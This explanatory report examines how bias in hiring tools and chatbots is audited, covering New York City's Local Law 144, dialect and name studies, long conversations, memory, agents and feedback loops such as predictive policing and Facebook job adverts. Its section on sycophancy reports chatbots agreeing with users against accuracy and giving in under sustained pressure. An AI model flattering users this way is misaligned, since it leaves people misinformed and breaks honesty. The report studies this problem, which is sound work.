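Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised its measure of bias for tools that produce scores. They worked at Holistic AI, which later performed many of the audits. An early version of the rules compared groups' average scores, and a revised version compared the share of each group scoring above the median. The researchers argue that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because groups can match on either one and still differ elsewhere in the range of scores.

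Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the median score is 50.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 15 | 5 |
| Above 50 but below 90 | 35 | 45 |
| 50 or below | 50 | 50 |

Half of each group scores above the median, so the audit reports a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. But the employer has time to interview only the 20 people who scored 90 or more. It interviews 15% of group A and 5% of group B, a ratio of 0.33. Another employer might use the same tool to reject only the lowest scorers, and would need to know how the groups differ at the bottom of the range. An auditor could help both employers by reporting the ratio at the cut-off each one uses.

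Even at the right cut-off, equal selection rates do not prove equal treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that 40 of each could do well. The tool recommends the 40 able men and 40 women picked at random, of whom only 16 on average are able. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the tool has missed an average of 24 able women and no able men. A tool that picked everyone at random would also get a ratio of about 1.00 in a large sample, and would be useless to the employer.

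An accurate tool can also look biased. If the women who apply for a job happen to be much better qualified than the men, it will recommend more women and produce a low ratio for men. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out in the comments on the draft rules that the four-fifths rule can also fail a small gap and pass a large one. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail, although they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% pass with a gap of 19 points.

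A good practical defence of the impact ratio is that it needs no ground truth and anyone can check it from four numbers. Employers can't see how the people they rejected would have performed, and for the people they hired they have mostly managers' opinions, which may be biased. If the law had required error rates, auditors would have had to invent a definition of a good employee, and O'Sullivan warned that vendors could game such definitions.

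That defence explains why the law does not measure accuracy, but it does not justify using the median, pooling different jobs or leaving out applicants whose race is unknown. An auditor does not need to know who would have been good at the work to report ratios at the real cut-off, separate them by job and publish the selection rate of people who did not state their race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend similar changes. The city could therefore make the audits much more informative while keeping its simple measure.

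### Who acts on a bad result?

The city relies mainly on complaints to find employers that break the law. DCWP's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice. But if an employer decides that the law doesn't cover its tool and sends no notice, applicants have little reason to suspect that software scored them.

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

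The low number of complaints turned out to be weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits under the law.

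The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's work on 32 companies. The department had found one problem among them, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison tested whether the department could recognise a deficient audit. It did not measure how many other employers had failed to publish a required one.

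According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and use more technical help. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all 17 possible violations. Better complaint handling will do little to find employers whose applicants never learn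 that a tool assessed them.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the first initiatives, on hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) counted algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

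With more staff, the department could make employers publish missing audits and correct poor ones. It still could not use Local Law 144 to make an employer replace a tool because of its impact ratios. The city would need to use its anti-discrimination law for that, which a separate body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

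## How does bias emerge in conversation with a user?

A hiring tool usually assesses each applicant once, but a chatbot may talk to the same person for months. It can treat that person differently from other users even though its weights, the numbers that training produced, are the same for everyone. This is because the model computes each reply from its context, meaning all the text it receives: the company's instructions, any saved notes about the user, the conversation so far and the latest message. Two people who want the same advice rarely supply the same text. Companies also retrain models on users' feedback, which does change the weights.

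Bias that arises in use is hard to separate from bias at launch, because the tendency is already in the weights at release and users' words bring it out. An auditor could find it before launch by using similar words in tests. The simplest test, a single plain question with no hint of who is asking, includes almost none of them.

### What dialect gives away

People reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and translations of the same tweets into standard American English. Without mentioning race, they put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared how likely 12 language models were to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They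 repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because people who speak differently often talk about different things.

In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAVE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAVE speakers and 22.8% with standard English speakers. They also matched AAVE speakers with less prestigious jobs.

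Asking the models directly about African Americans would have missed this bias. When the researchers did so with GPT-4, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but when it had only the dialect to go on, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Training on human feedback seems to have improved only the direct answers. GPT-3.5, which had that training, was more favourable than GPT-3 when asked openly about African Americans, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly better.

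These models are now old, and courts do not sentence people based on a tweet. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had newer models rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The AAVE versions still scored worse. The gap widened when a model saw both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants, although this was less consistent across other versions of one of the models. The researchers then retrained a model to give both versions equal scores. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did not reliably do so in side-by-side comparisons. A developer who tested only single ratings could have concluded that the bias was fixed.

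### Names, and a difference that no user can see

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined how ChatGPT treats its own users, whereas the dialect studies asked models to judge other people. Researchers at OpenAI took about 1.1 million opening messages from real conversations and generated new replies to them, changing only the user's stored name. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the replies without being shown which name had received which.

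Replies vary by chance, so a model might tell Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor even if the names had no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs, in which John got the nursing advice, from the rate of stereotyped pairs. The resulting rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below one in 1,000 pairs for ordinary messages. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of replies.

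It did find much smaller differences in style. For GPT-4o mini, the judge picked the reply to the female name as the one with simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference.

Suppose a user called Ashley asks why her computer program keeps crashing. She gets a sensible reply and never sees the one a user called Anthony would have received. If she became suspicious, she could ask a friend called Anthony to send the same questions from his account, but they would have to compare many replies to detect a bias.

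| Questions both of them ask | Times Ashley's reply is simpler, on average | Range chance alone would produce 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 40–60 |
| 1,000 | 521 | 469–531 |
| 10,000 | 5,210 | 4,902–5,098 |
| 100,000 | 52,100 | 49,690–50,310 |

Even after 1,000 questions, the result would look like chance. An auditor would need about 4,400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Across a million questions, the woman would get the simpler reply about 42,000 more times than the man, yet no single user would have grounds for a complaint.

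OpenAI could measure this because it had 100,000 real messages and could change the name while keeping the question the same. Ordinary usage records would not be enough, since men and women may ask different things. OpenAI could run the same test on a new model before release, using messages sent to an older one.

A detected difference is not necessarily important. Human raters' judgments of which replies were simpler had a correlation of only 0.48 with the judge's, compared with 0.86 for gender stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues therefore expect people to see an even smaller gap.

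### Why one signal is not enough

An auditor who gets a good result when testing a model with names learns little about how it responds to other signs of identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, in situations where race and gender should not affect the answer. The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways: a name, a translation of the prompt into African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation from a real person of that race, or an explicit label.

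They measured how much each signal changed the answers compared with asking the same questions without a signal. When they used the same kind of signal for Black and White users, the shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When they used different kinds of signal for the same race, the correlation fell to 0.66. The choice of signal affected the answers more than the race it was meant to convey.

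An audit that relies on one signal can therefore get the direction of a bias wrong. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and topic, at least one signal showed Black users doing better and another showed them doing worse, by more than sampling error would explain. A single-signal audit would have differed from the majority of signals on the direction in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority can be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. Results based on names rarely differed from the majority, while those based on dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race.

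A model can respond differently to a user's dialect without inferring the user's race. One of the three models, OLMo2, never identified writers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as Black when asked to guess their race, yet it showed the largest gaps between dialects. It may have been reacting to grammar or informality. Preventing a model from guessing race would leave such a gap in place.

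Open statements of identity can have larger effects than hints. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found more bias with highly explicit signals, and Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect widened the gap they measured. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they named the racial group, so an auditor has to test both open statements and hints.

### Does bias build up over a long conversation?

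At each turn, the model receives the earlier messages again, including its own replies, so a biased assumption near the start can influence everything after it. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes this risk.

*FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models with about 10,000 scripted five-turn conversations. In some, the user mentions a group early on and later asks a loaded question about "them". The researchers gave six models the last question alone, then again after the four earlier turns. Five of the six gave biased answers more often with the earlier turns included, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points. Google's Gemma gave them less often, mainly because of one task that required a fixed answer format.

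Many of these scripts were designed to trick the model, and they continued in the same way whatever it replied. They are better evidence of what a determined user can provoke than of what happens in ordinary use.

To make the conversation more natural, *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to play the user and write each question after reading the previous answer. The questions had to stay near a chosen stereotype without stating it outright or using slurs. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the six models tested, endorsed the stereotype 4.2% of the time when asked a single direct question. Over five turns, 18.8% of its conversations contained at least one biased reply, and a further 11.3% had their first between turns six and ten.

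This rise could come from having more chances to fail rather than from bias building up. If each reply independently had a 4.2% chance of being biased, 19% of five-turn conversations and 35% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one biased reply. The observed figures were 18.8% and 30%. The comparison is rough because the single question was worded differently, but Hida and colleagues also found that the rate per turn fluctuated without rising steadily and that biased replies seldom came in long runs.

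A one-question test would still miss most of these failures, and a five-turn test would miss those that first appear after the fifth turn. Developers can catch more of them by testing longer conversations, whether or not bias accumulates.

Both benchmarks measure whether a model endorses stereotypes, not whether it treats some users worse than others. To test for worse treatment, an auditor would have to hold the same long conversation twice, posing as a different user each time. This is difficult because once the first replies differ, the two users may ask different things next, and nobody can tell from an old transcript what they would have asked. Eloundou and colleagues therefore tested only opening messages.

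### What the chatbot remembers

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. In 2024, the most common note was the user's name, according to Eloundou and colleagues.

The way a company supplies a user's name to a model can affect how biased the responses are. The OpenAI researchers gave the model the same kinds of names through memory and through custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the names came through memory. This may be because the custom profile came with text stating that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

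Longer profiles can affect accuracy too. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models invented user profiles and tested how well the models understood emotional situations. The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models. Several of the strongest models performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers, although the correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

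A test from a new account would find none of this because the account has no stored memories. Developers can test with invented profiles before launch, and *The Personalization Trap* recommends checking for such gaps before adding memory to a product. But an invented profile doesn't closely resemble the notes a system accumulates over a year of questions about someone's health, work and marriage. Raman and colleagues want the operators of these systems to disclose how they personalise them. Outside auditors would then at least know what to imitate.

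### Agreeing with everyone

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose one user writes, "Rent control always backfires, doesn't it?" and another writes, "Rent control obviously works, doesn't it?" A sycophantic chatbot agrees with both. It might still give a balanced account of the evidence when asked neutrally, so a test that used only the neutral question would not detect the sycophancy. The company's usage statistics could also look balanced, with half the answers in favour of rent control and half against.

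An auditor can expose this bias by asking the same question twice, stating the opposite opinion the second time. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) took a related approach, comparing ChatGPT's answers when memory or custom instructions indicated different political leanings. It warns that users may not know a system has profiled them this way.

Some models hold their position at first and give in later. In one of Fan and colleagues' tasks, the user keeps rejecting the model's answers and insists that the request involves no bias. When the conversations were about stereotypes, Llama 3.1 ended with a biased reply in 33% of them, compared with 7% for the version of ChatGPT they tested. *Beyond Single-Turn* describes another benchmark, which found that training meant to make models behave well can make them more likely to conform, and that models which reason before answering hold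 out longer but still yield under sustained pressure. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

Where opinions differ by age, religion or region, sycophancy could leave some groups worse informed than others. Sycophancy benchmarks don't establish this, because they measure how easily a model gives in to users, not what those users end up believing.

### Agents and everyday choices

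An agent makes many small choices for its user, and a bad guess about the user can affect those choices without appearing in anything the agent writes. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such guesses in everyday choices. They took 268 activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time, and GPT-5.4 wrote situations with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. GPT-5.4 then made each choice while playing invented people, 20 from each group, who differed by race, gender identity or politics.

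The researchers found 506 cases in which the groups chose differently. Only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters tended to avoid forms and official channels. If a real agent acted on that pattern, it might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving its user with less evidence in a later dispute.

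The 506 cases came from 804 combinations of activity and characteristic, but this 63% rate does not measure how often bias affects everyday choices. When a situation produced no difference, the researchers could have the model write another, up to three times, and they did not correct for the extra attempts. The model was also playing these people, whereas a real agent works for them. Two other models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 cases retested, but they used the same invented people, and some of the stereotypes may have entered when a model wrote their backgrounds and preferences.

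In the second part of the study, 500 American adults judged which disparities deserve attention by comparing pairs of cases, making 8,010 choices about which to review first. They prioritised cases with high stakes and cases where everyone in a group behaved identically. The size of the gap, which conventional audits emphasise, predicted their choices only for politics. Individual participants agreed on a repeated pair just 52.9% of the time, barely above chance, but some cases clearly stood out when the researchers combined all the answers.

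Participants also tended to excuse stereotypes they believed. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, but another thought it was realistic. Participants can point auditors to cases they would have overlooked, but a disparity can still be harmful even if participants approve of it.

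### When is a different answer a bias?

Users often want a chatbot to adapt to them. A beginner needs a simpler explanation than an engineer, and someone who has mentioned a nut allergy shouldn't have to repeat it each time they ask for a recipe. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* cites evidence that tailoring answers to social groups can make them more helpful. Counting every difference as bias would make a chatbot that ignored all differences between users the fairest. Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot that never replied would also have no name bias.

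The same reply can be helpful or biased depending on the reason for it. Alexander and colleagues mention an agent that books a flight with two stops because it assumes the traveller wants to save money. The booking is helpful if she asked for the cheapest ticket, but it is stereotyping if the agent guessed from her name or dialect that she couldn't afford a direct flight. An auditor cannot tell which happened from the booking alone and needs to know what the traveller said.

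A detail about the user should also affect the answer only if it is relevant. A patient's age can change the right medical advice, but a job applicant's race should not change the salary a chatbot suggests. Adapting the style should not make the substance worse. Simpler wording is useful if it keeps all the facts, options and warnings. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan and others in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less education.

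Satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to this kind of bias, because people may enjoy a sycophantic answer, and the traveller doesn't know about the direct flight she wasn't shown. Some cases will remain a matter of taste. For example, a user with an Asian-sounding name might get more recommendations for Asian restaurants and be either pleased or annoyed. The chatbot could ask what they feel like eating.

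## How do feedback loops make a small bias grow?

The conversational biases above mostly affect one user at a time. A bias can also grow across many users when a system's outputs influence what the system or the people around it learn next. In one kind of feedback loop, a developer retrains the system on data that the system's earlier decisions produced, as chatbot companies do when they train on users' ratings. In the other, people pick up the system's bias and apply it in their own judgements. Researchers can explain the retraining loop well with mathematical models, but there is little public evidence of how fast it runs in real products. The evidence on the second loop comes mainly from short experiments.

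### Patrols that follow their own records

Some police forces have used software that predicts where crime will occur and sends officers there. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software bases its next predictions on those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls.

Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in area A, and each black ball for one recorded in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball from the urn, puts it back and patrols the area it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. An area with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which produce more records. Officers in the model find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which is a generous assumption about the police.

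Suppose the two areas have equal crime, so each should get half the patrols. The urn does not tend towards that split. If it starts with $n_r$ red and $n_b$ black balls, area A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from $\mathrm{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of the areas will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With 100 of each, there is a 95% chance that area A's long-run share will be within about seven percentage points of half.

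When crime rates are equal, the loop does not favour either area, so an area that starts with 51% of the records will, on average, end with 51%. But the patrols keep reproducing whatever split the early records happened to have. If the officer chose areas by tossing a coin, the records would eventually show that the crime rates were equal.

A small real difference in crime has a larger effect. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Ensign and colleagues hold that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give area B 52.4% of them. They prove that the feedback loop eventually sends every patrol to area B, regardless of the starting records.

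This can take a very long time if the software keeps every record, because the old, balanced records slow the loop down. If the software starts with 100 crimes in each area, area B will typically have to accumulate about 420 million recorded crimes before it holds 80% of the total. If the software instead uses only the latest period's records, area B's odds of a patrol rise by a factor of 1.1 each period, and its share passes 80% in the fifteenth period. Real systems often discard old data. In the researchers' simulation of PredPol, a product then used in Los Angeles, the software trained on the previous 180 days of records.

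For that simulation they used police records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use based on public health data, both from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. In the urn model, it ended up with all of them. The researchers also ran PredPol's prediction method 300 times, simulating a year each time. The split varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct level.

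These are simulations, and real police also learn about crime from residents' calls, which don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Their formula suggests that the reports can weaken it considerably. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, and equal weight on residents' reports and officers' discoveries, area B gets 53.6% of the patrols, only slightly more than the correct 52.4%. However, the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

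### From 51% to 80%

The same arithmetic applies to a job advert. Suppose men and women use a website in equal numbers and are equally interested in a job, but the site gives men 51% of the showings. The site then retrains its software on the responses, and each retraining exaggerates the existing skew a little. To represent this, take the odds that a showing goes to a man, 51 to 49, and raise them to the power 1.1 at every round. After $n$ rounds, the odds are

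$$o_n = \left(\frac{51}{49}\right)^{1.1^n}$$

and men's share of the showings is $o_n/(1+o_n)$.

| Retraining rounds | Men's share of showings | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 51.1% | 0.96 |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.88 |
| 24 | 59.7% | 0.67 |
| 36 | 77.5% | 0.29 |
| 38 | 81.7% | 0.22 |
| 48 | 98.0% | 0.02 |

The first round moves men's share by only 0.1 percentage points. Growth then speeds up because the logarithm of the odds compounds at 10% a round. Men's share passes 80% at round 38, just over three years in if the site retrains monthly and less than nine months in if it retrains weekly. Even at its fastest, the share moves by only about two percentage points a round, so an alarm that compares each round with the last could easily miss the change.

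An audit before launch would find an impact ratio of 0.96, above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. With monthly retraining, the ratio would fall to 0.88 after one year, which still passes, and below 0.8 after two. A yearly audit would therefore miss the bias until the end of the second year, when men would be seeing the advert about one and a half times as often as women.

All this depends on the exponent, which is invented for the example. If the site gave each sex a share of showings equal to its share of the last round's clicks, the exponent would be 1 and men's share would stay at 51%. For the skew to grow, something has to exaggerate the difference, such as a rule that favours the users who seem most likely to click. An exponent of 0.9 would make the skew shrink. The example also assumes that the site learns only from the latest round, that the exponent never changes and that nobody intervenes.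 In reality, men who had seen the advert many times might stop clicking, which would slow the loop or reverse it.

### Ways to damp a loop

A developer can weaken a feedback loop by making some decisions at random. Suppose the website in the example divides a fraction of its showings equally between men and women, whatever the software predicts, and retrains on all its showings. If that fraction is 5%, men's share still grows, but more slowly, and levels off at about 88%. At 10%, men's share shrinks, but takes about 69 rounds to fall from 51% to 50.5%. At 20%, the same fall takes six rounds. The fraction must be above about 9% for men's share to shrink, and this threshold would be higher if each retraining exaggerated the skew more.

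Random showings cost money because some go to people who are less likely to respond. Random patrols send some police to places where the software predicts less crime. One way to limit both problems is to make only a small number of decisions at random and retrain the software only on those. Its earlier choices then have no effect on its training data, but its predictions are noisier because the sample is small.

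Developers can also correct the data for how often each group was shown an advert. Suppose the site shows the advert 510 times to men and 490 times to women, and a tenth of the showings to each group lead to a click, giving 51 clicks from men and 49 from women. Software that learns from the number of clicks will rate men as more interested. Dividing clicks by showings removes the difference.

Ensign and colleagues applied a similar correction to policing. If the software sends officers to area A 90% of the time, the police leave 90% of the crimes discovered there out of the software's data, but only 10% of those discovered in area B. With equal crime rates, 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B would become 9 and 9. The correction changes only the records that go into the prediction software. In the simulations it kept patrols near the correct split, although the results were still noisy.

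The correction needs some data from every group. If women never see the advert, there are no clicks from women to reweight, so the site must still show it to some users at random. The correction also fails if the records are biased. An officer might record an offence in one neighbourhood and ignore the same offence in another, and the correction would treat both neighbourhoods' records as accurate. Ensign and colleagues warn that their remedy may not work once discovered and reported crime no longer reflect true crime.

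### Facebook's job adverts

Facebook's software for delivering job adverts learned from users' behaviour and produced a large bias. When an advertiser chooses an audience, the software decides which members see the advert, partly by predicting who will respond. The US housing department sued Facebook over discriminatory adverts, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the delivery system played a part.

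For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought adverts for 11 kinds of job and gave them all the same target audience, budget and running time. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The whole study ran hundreds of adverts and cost just over $8,500.

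The researchers also tested whether the skew came from users' reactions to each advert. They ran one advert for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, then swapped the pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the two audiences had almost reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. In another test they made the pictures 98% transparent, so users saw only a white square. Across the whole US audience, men still made up 58% of those reached by adverts with invisible pictures of stereotypically male interests, compared with 44% for stereotypically female ones. Facebook's software must have classified the pictures itself and predicted who would like them.

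The skew was therefore present from the start of each campaign. Past clicks probably contributed, since advertising platforms use responses to earlier adverts to decide who sees new ones. But the experiments don't show the skew growing from one version of the software to the next. To show that, someone would have to run the same adverts through successive versions.

Some skews in advertising arise without any learning. *Algorithmic Bias*, a study of adverts for careers in science and technology, found that advertisers pay more to reach women, who may be more likely to buy something after clicking. An advertiser with a small budget can therefore lose the auctions to show adverts to women. Ali and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only an advert's budget. The version with the smallest budget reached an audience that was more than 55% men, and the version with the largest reached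 one that was less than 45% men. But price cannot explain why their job adverts reached different audiences, because those adverts had equal budgets and competed for the same users at the same time.

A company might also defend a skew by arguing that more men than women are qualified for certain jobs. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test that accounts for differences in qualifications. They found a gender skew that these differences could not justify on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn. This suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without one, although a test can miss a small skew.

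Journalists and campaigners found similar results outside the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an experiment in which Facebook showed an advert for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. In 2021, the campaign group Global Witness tested four British job adverts, asking only that Facebook show them to adults in the UK. According to HRreview, the audience was 96% men for a mechanic's job and 95% women for a nursery nurse's job. Global Witness complained to British regulators and asked Facebook for an explanation, but did not get one, according to its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023).

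In 2023 Global Witness repeated the test with real vacancies in six countries. Ekklesia reports that 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist in the Netherlands were women. In France, women made up only a quarter of the audience for an advert for a pilot. Global Witness and women's rights groups took these results to both countries' equality bodies that June.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the advertising algorithm learns from users' clicks, which can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted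 the algorithm. The ruling is not binding, but a court would have to consider it.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

The Dutch ruling came almost six years after Ali and colleagues published their evidence, and the French ruling six and a half years after. The skew may be much older, since outsiders could not see when it began. Meta made changes in the United States after lawsuits there, but Dotto reports that it did not apply them worldwide. Meta publicly defended itself by saying that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That does not answer the complaint, because neither Ali and colleagues nor Global Witness had targeted a particular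 gender.

Outsiders found this bias after launch by paying for adverts to test the system. Facebook could have found it before launch, and more easily. Its software predicted each advert's audience before anyone reacted to the advert, so the company could have run sample job adverts through it and compared the predictions for men and women.

### People learn the bias too

A system's bias can spread through people as well as through retraining. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants on how people absorb this bias.

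Researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. The model chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to what a participant would say. When a picture gives a model little information about the answer, the model can often improve its score by guessing the more common one. The researchers confirmed this by training the model on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then chose "more sad" every time, which is the best strategy when the faces don't help predict the answers.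 When they instead used correct answers with just enough switched to make 53% "more sad", the model's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A hiring model that learns from inconsistent recruiters could amplify their preferences in the same way.

Next, 50 new people did the task with the biased model. On each trial, they gave an answer, saw the model's and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the model's answer differed from theirs. More importantly, their initial answers on each trial became more biased. Before working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with it, this rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

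People who saw other participants' answers instead did not become significantly more biased, partly because those answers were less skewed than the model's. The label also mattered. Participants who saw the model's answers labeled as a person's reached only 55.3% in the last block. Those who saw human answers labeled as AI reached 54.6%, even though the same kind of answers had no significant effect when labeled as human.

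In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. A program that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their own estimates up by about two points over 30 trials. In a follow-up with 50 people and five times as many trials, the shift was five points. An accurate program improved people's accuracy by about as much as the biased one increased their bias. Yet participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, so users' own reports may not reveal a system's influence.

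The researchers then tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. They asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were white men. Participants were asked to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from a line-up of six people. They picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing any of the generated pictures, and 38% of the time after a series of trials in which they saw three of the pictures for a second and a half. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures, the rate did not change significantly.

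Glickman and Sharot replicated the dot and image results in their own follow-up experiments. They didn't test whether the effects last, so participants' judgements might have returned to normal the next day. The faces and dots were also unusually hard to judge, and people may rely less on a model when they have more time or know the subject well. The face experiment went from people to a model and back to people, but the researchers did not train a second model on the newly biased answers. It therefore shows each step in the loop, but not how far the bias would grow over many rounds.

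*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a later study, by Cheng and others in 2026, in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more trusting of the chatbot. The study did not test whether bias passes back and forth between people and models. But if users prefer replies that distort their judgement, their ratings will encourage a developer to produce more of them.

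Audits rarely measure what a system does to its users. Vadlamani and colleagues write that there are no good benchmarks for auditing how people interpret and respond to a model's outputs, and that it is unclear where to start. A system's influence on its users can also distort an ordinary audit, because auditors often use human judgements as the ground truth. In the face experiment, the model initially called about 15 percentage points more sets sad than the new participants did. By the last block, the gap was about 4 points. An auditor who used the participants as the standard would have reported that the model had become much less biased, although the model had not changed and the participants had moved towards it. An auditor could instead use human judgements collected before launch, or ask people who have never used the system.

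## What does monitoring after launch detect, and what slips past it?

After launch, an organisation can watch how people use its system instead of guessing. Users or outsiders will probably find any fault large enough for one person to recognise. A small or growing bias is harder to find, because someone has to measure the same quantity repeatedly for each group and compare the results with a measurement from around the time of launch.

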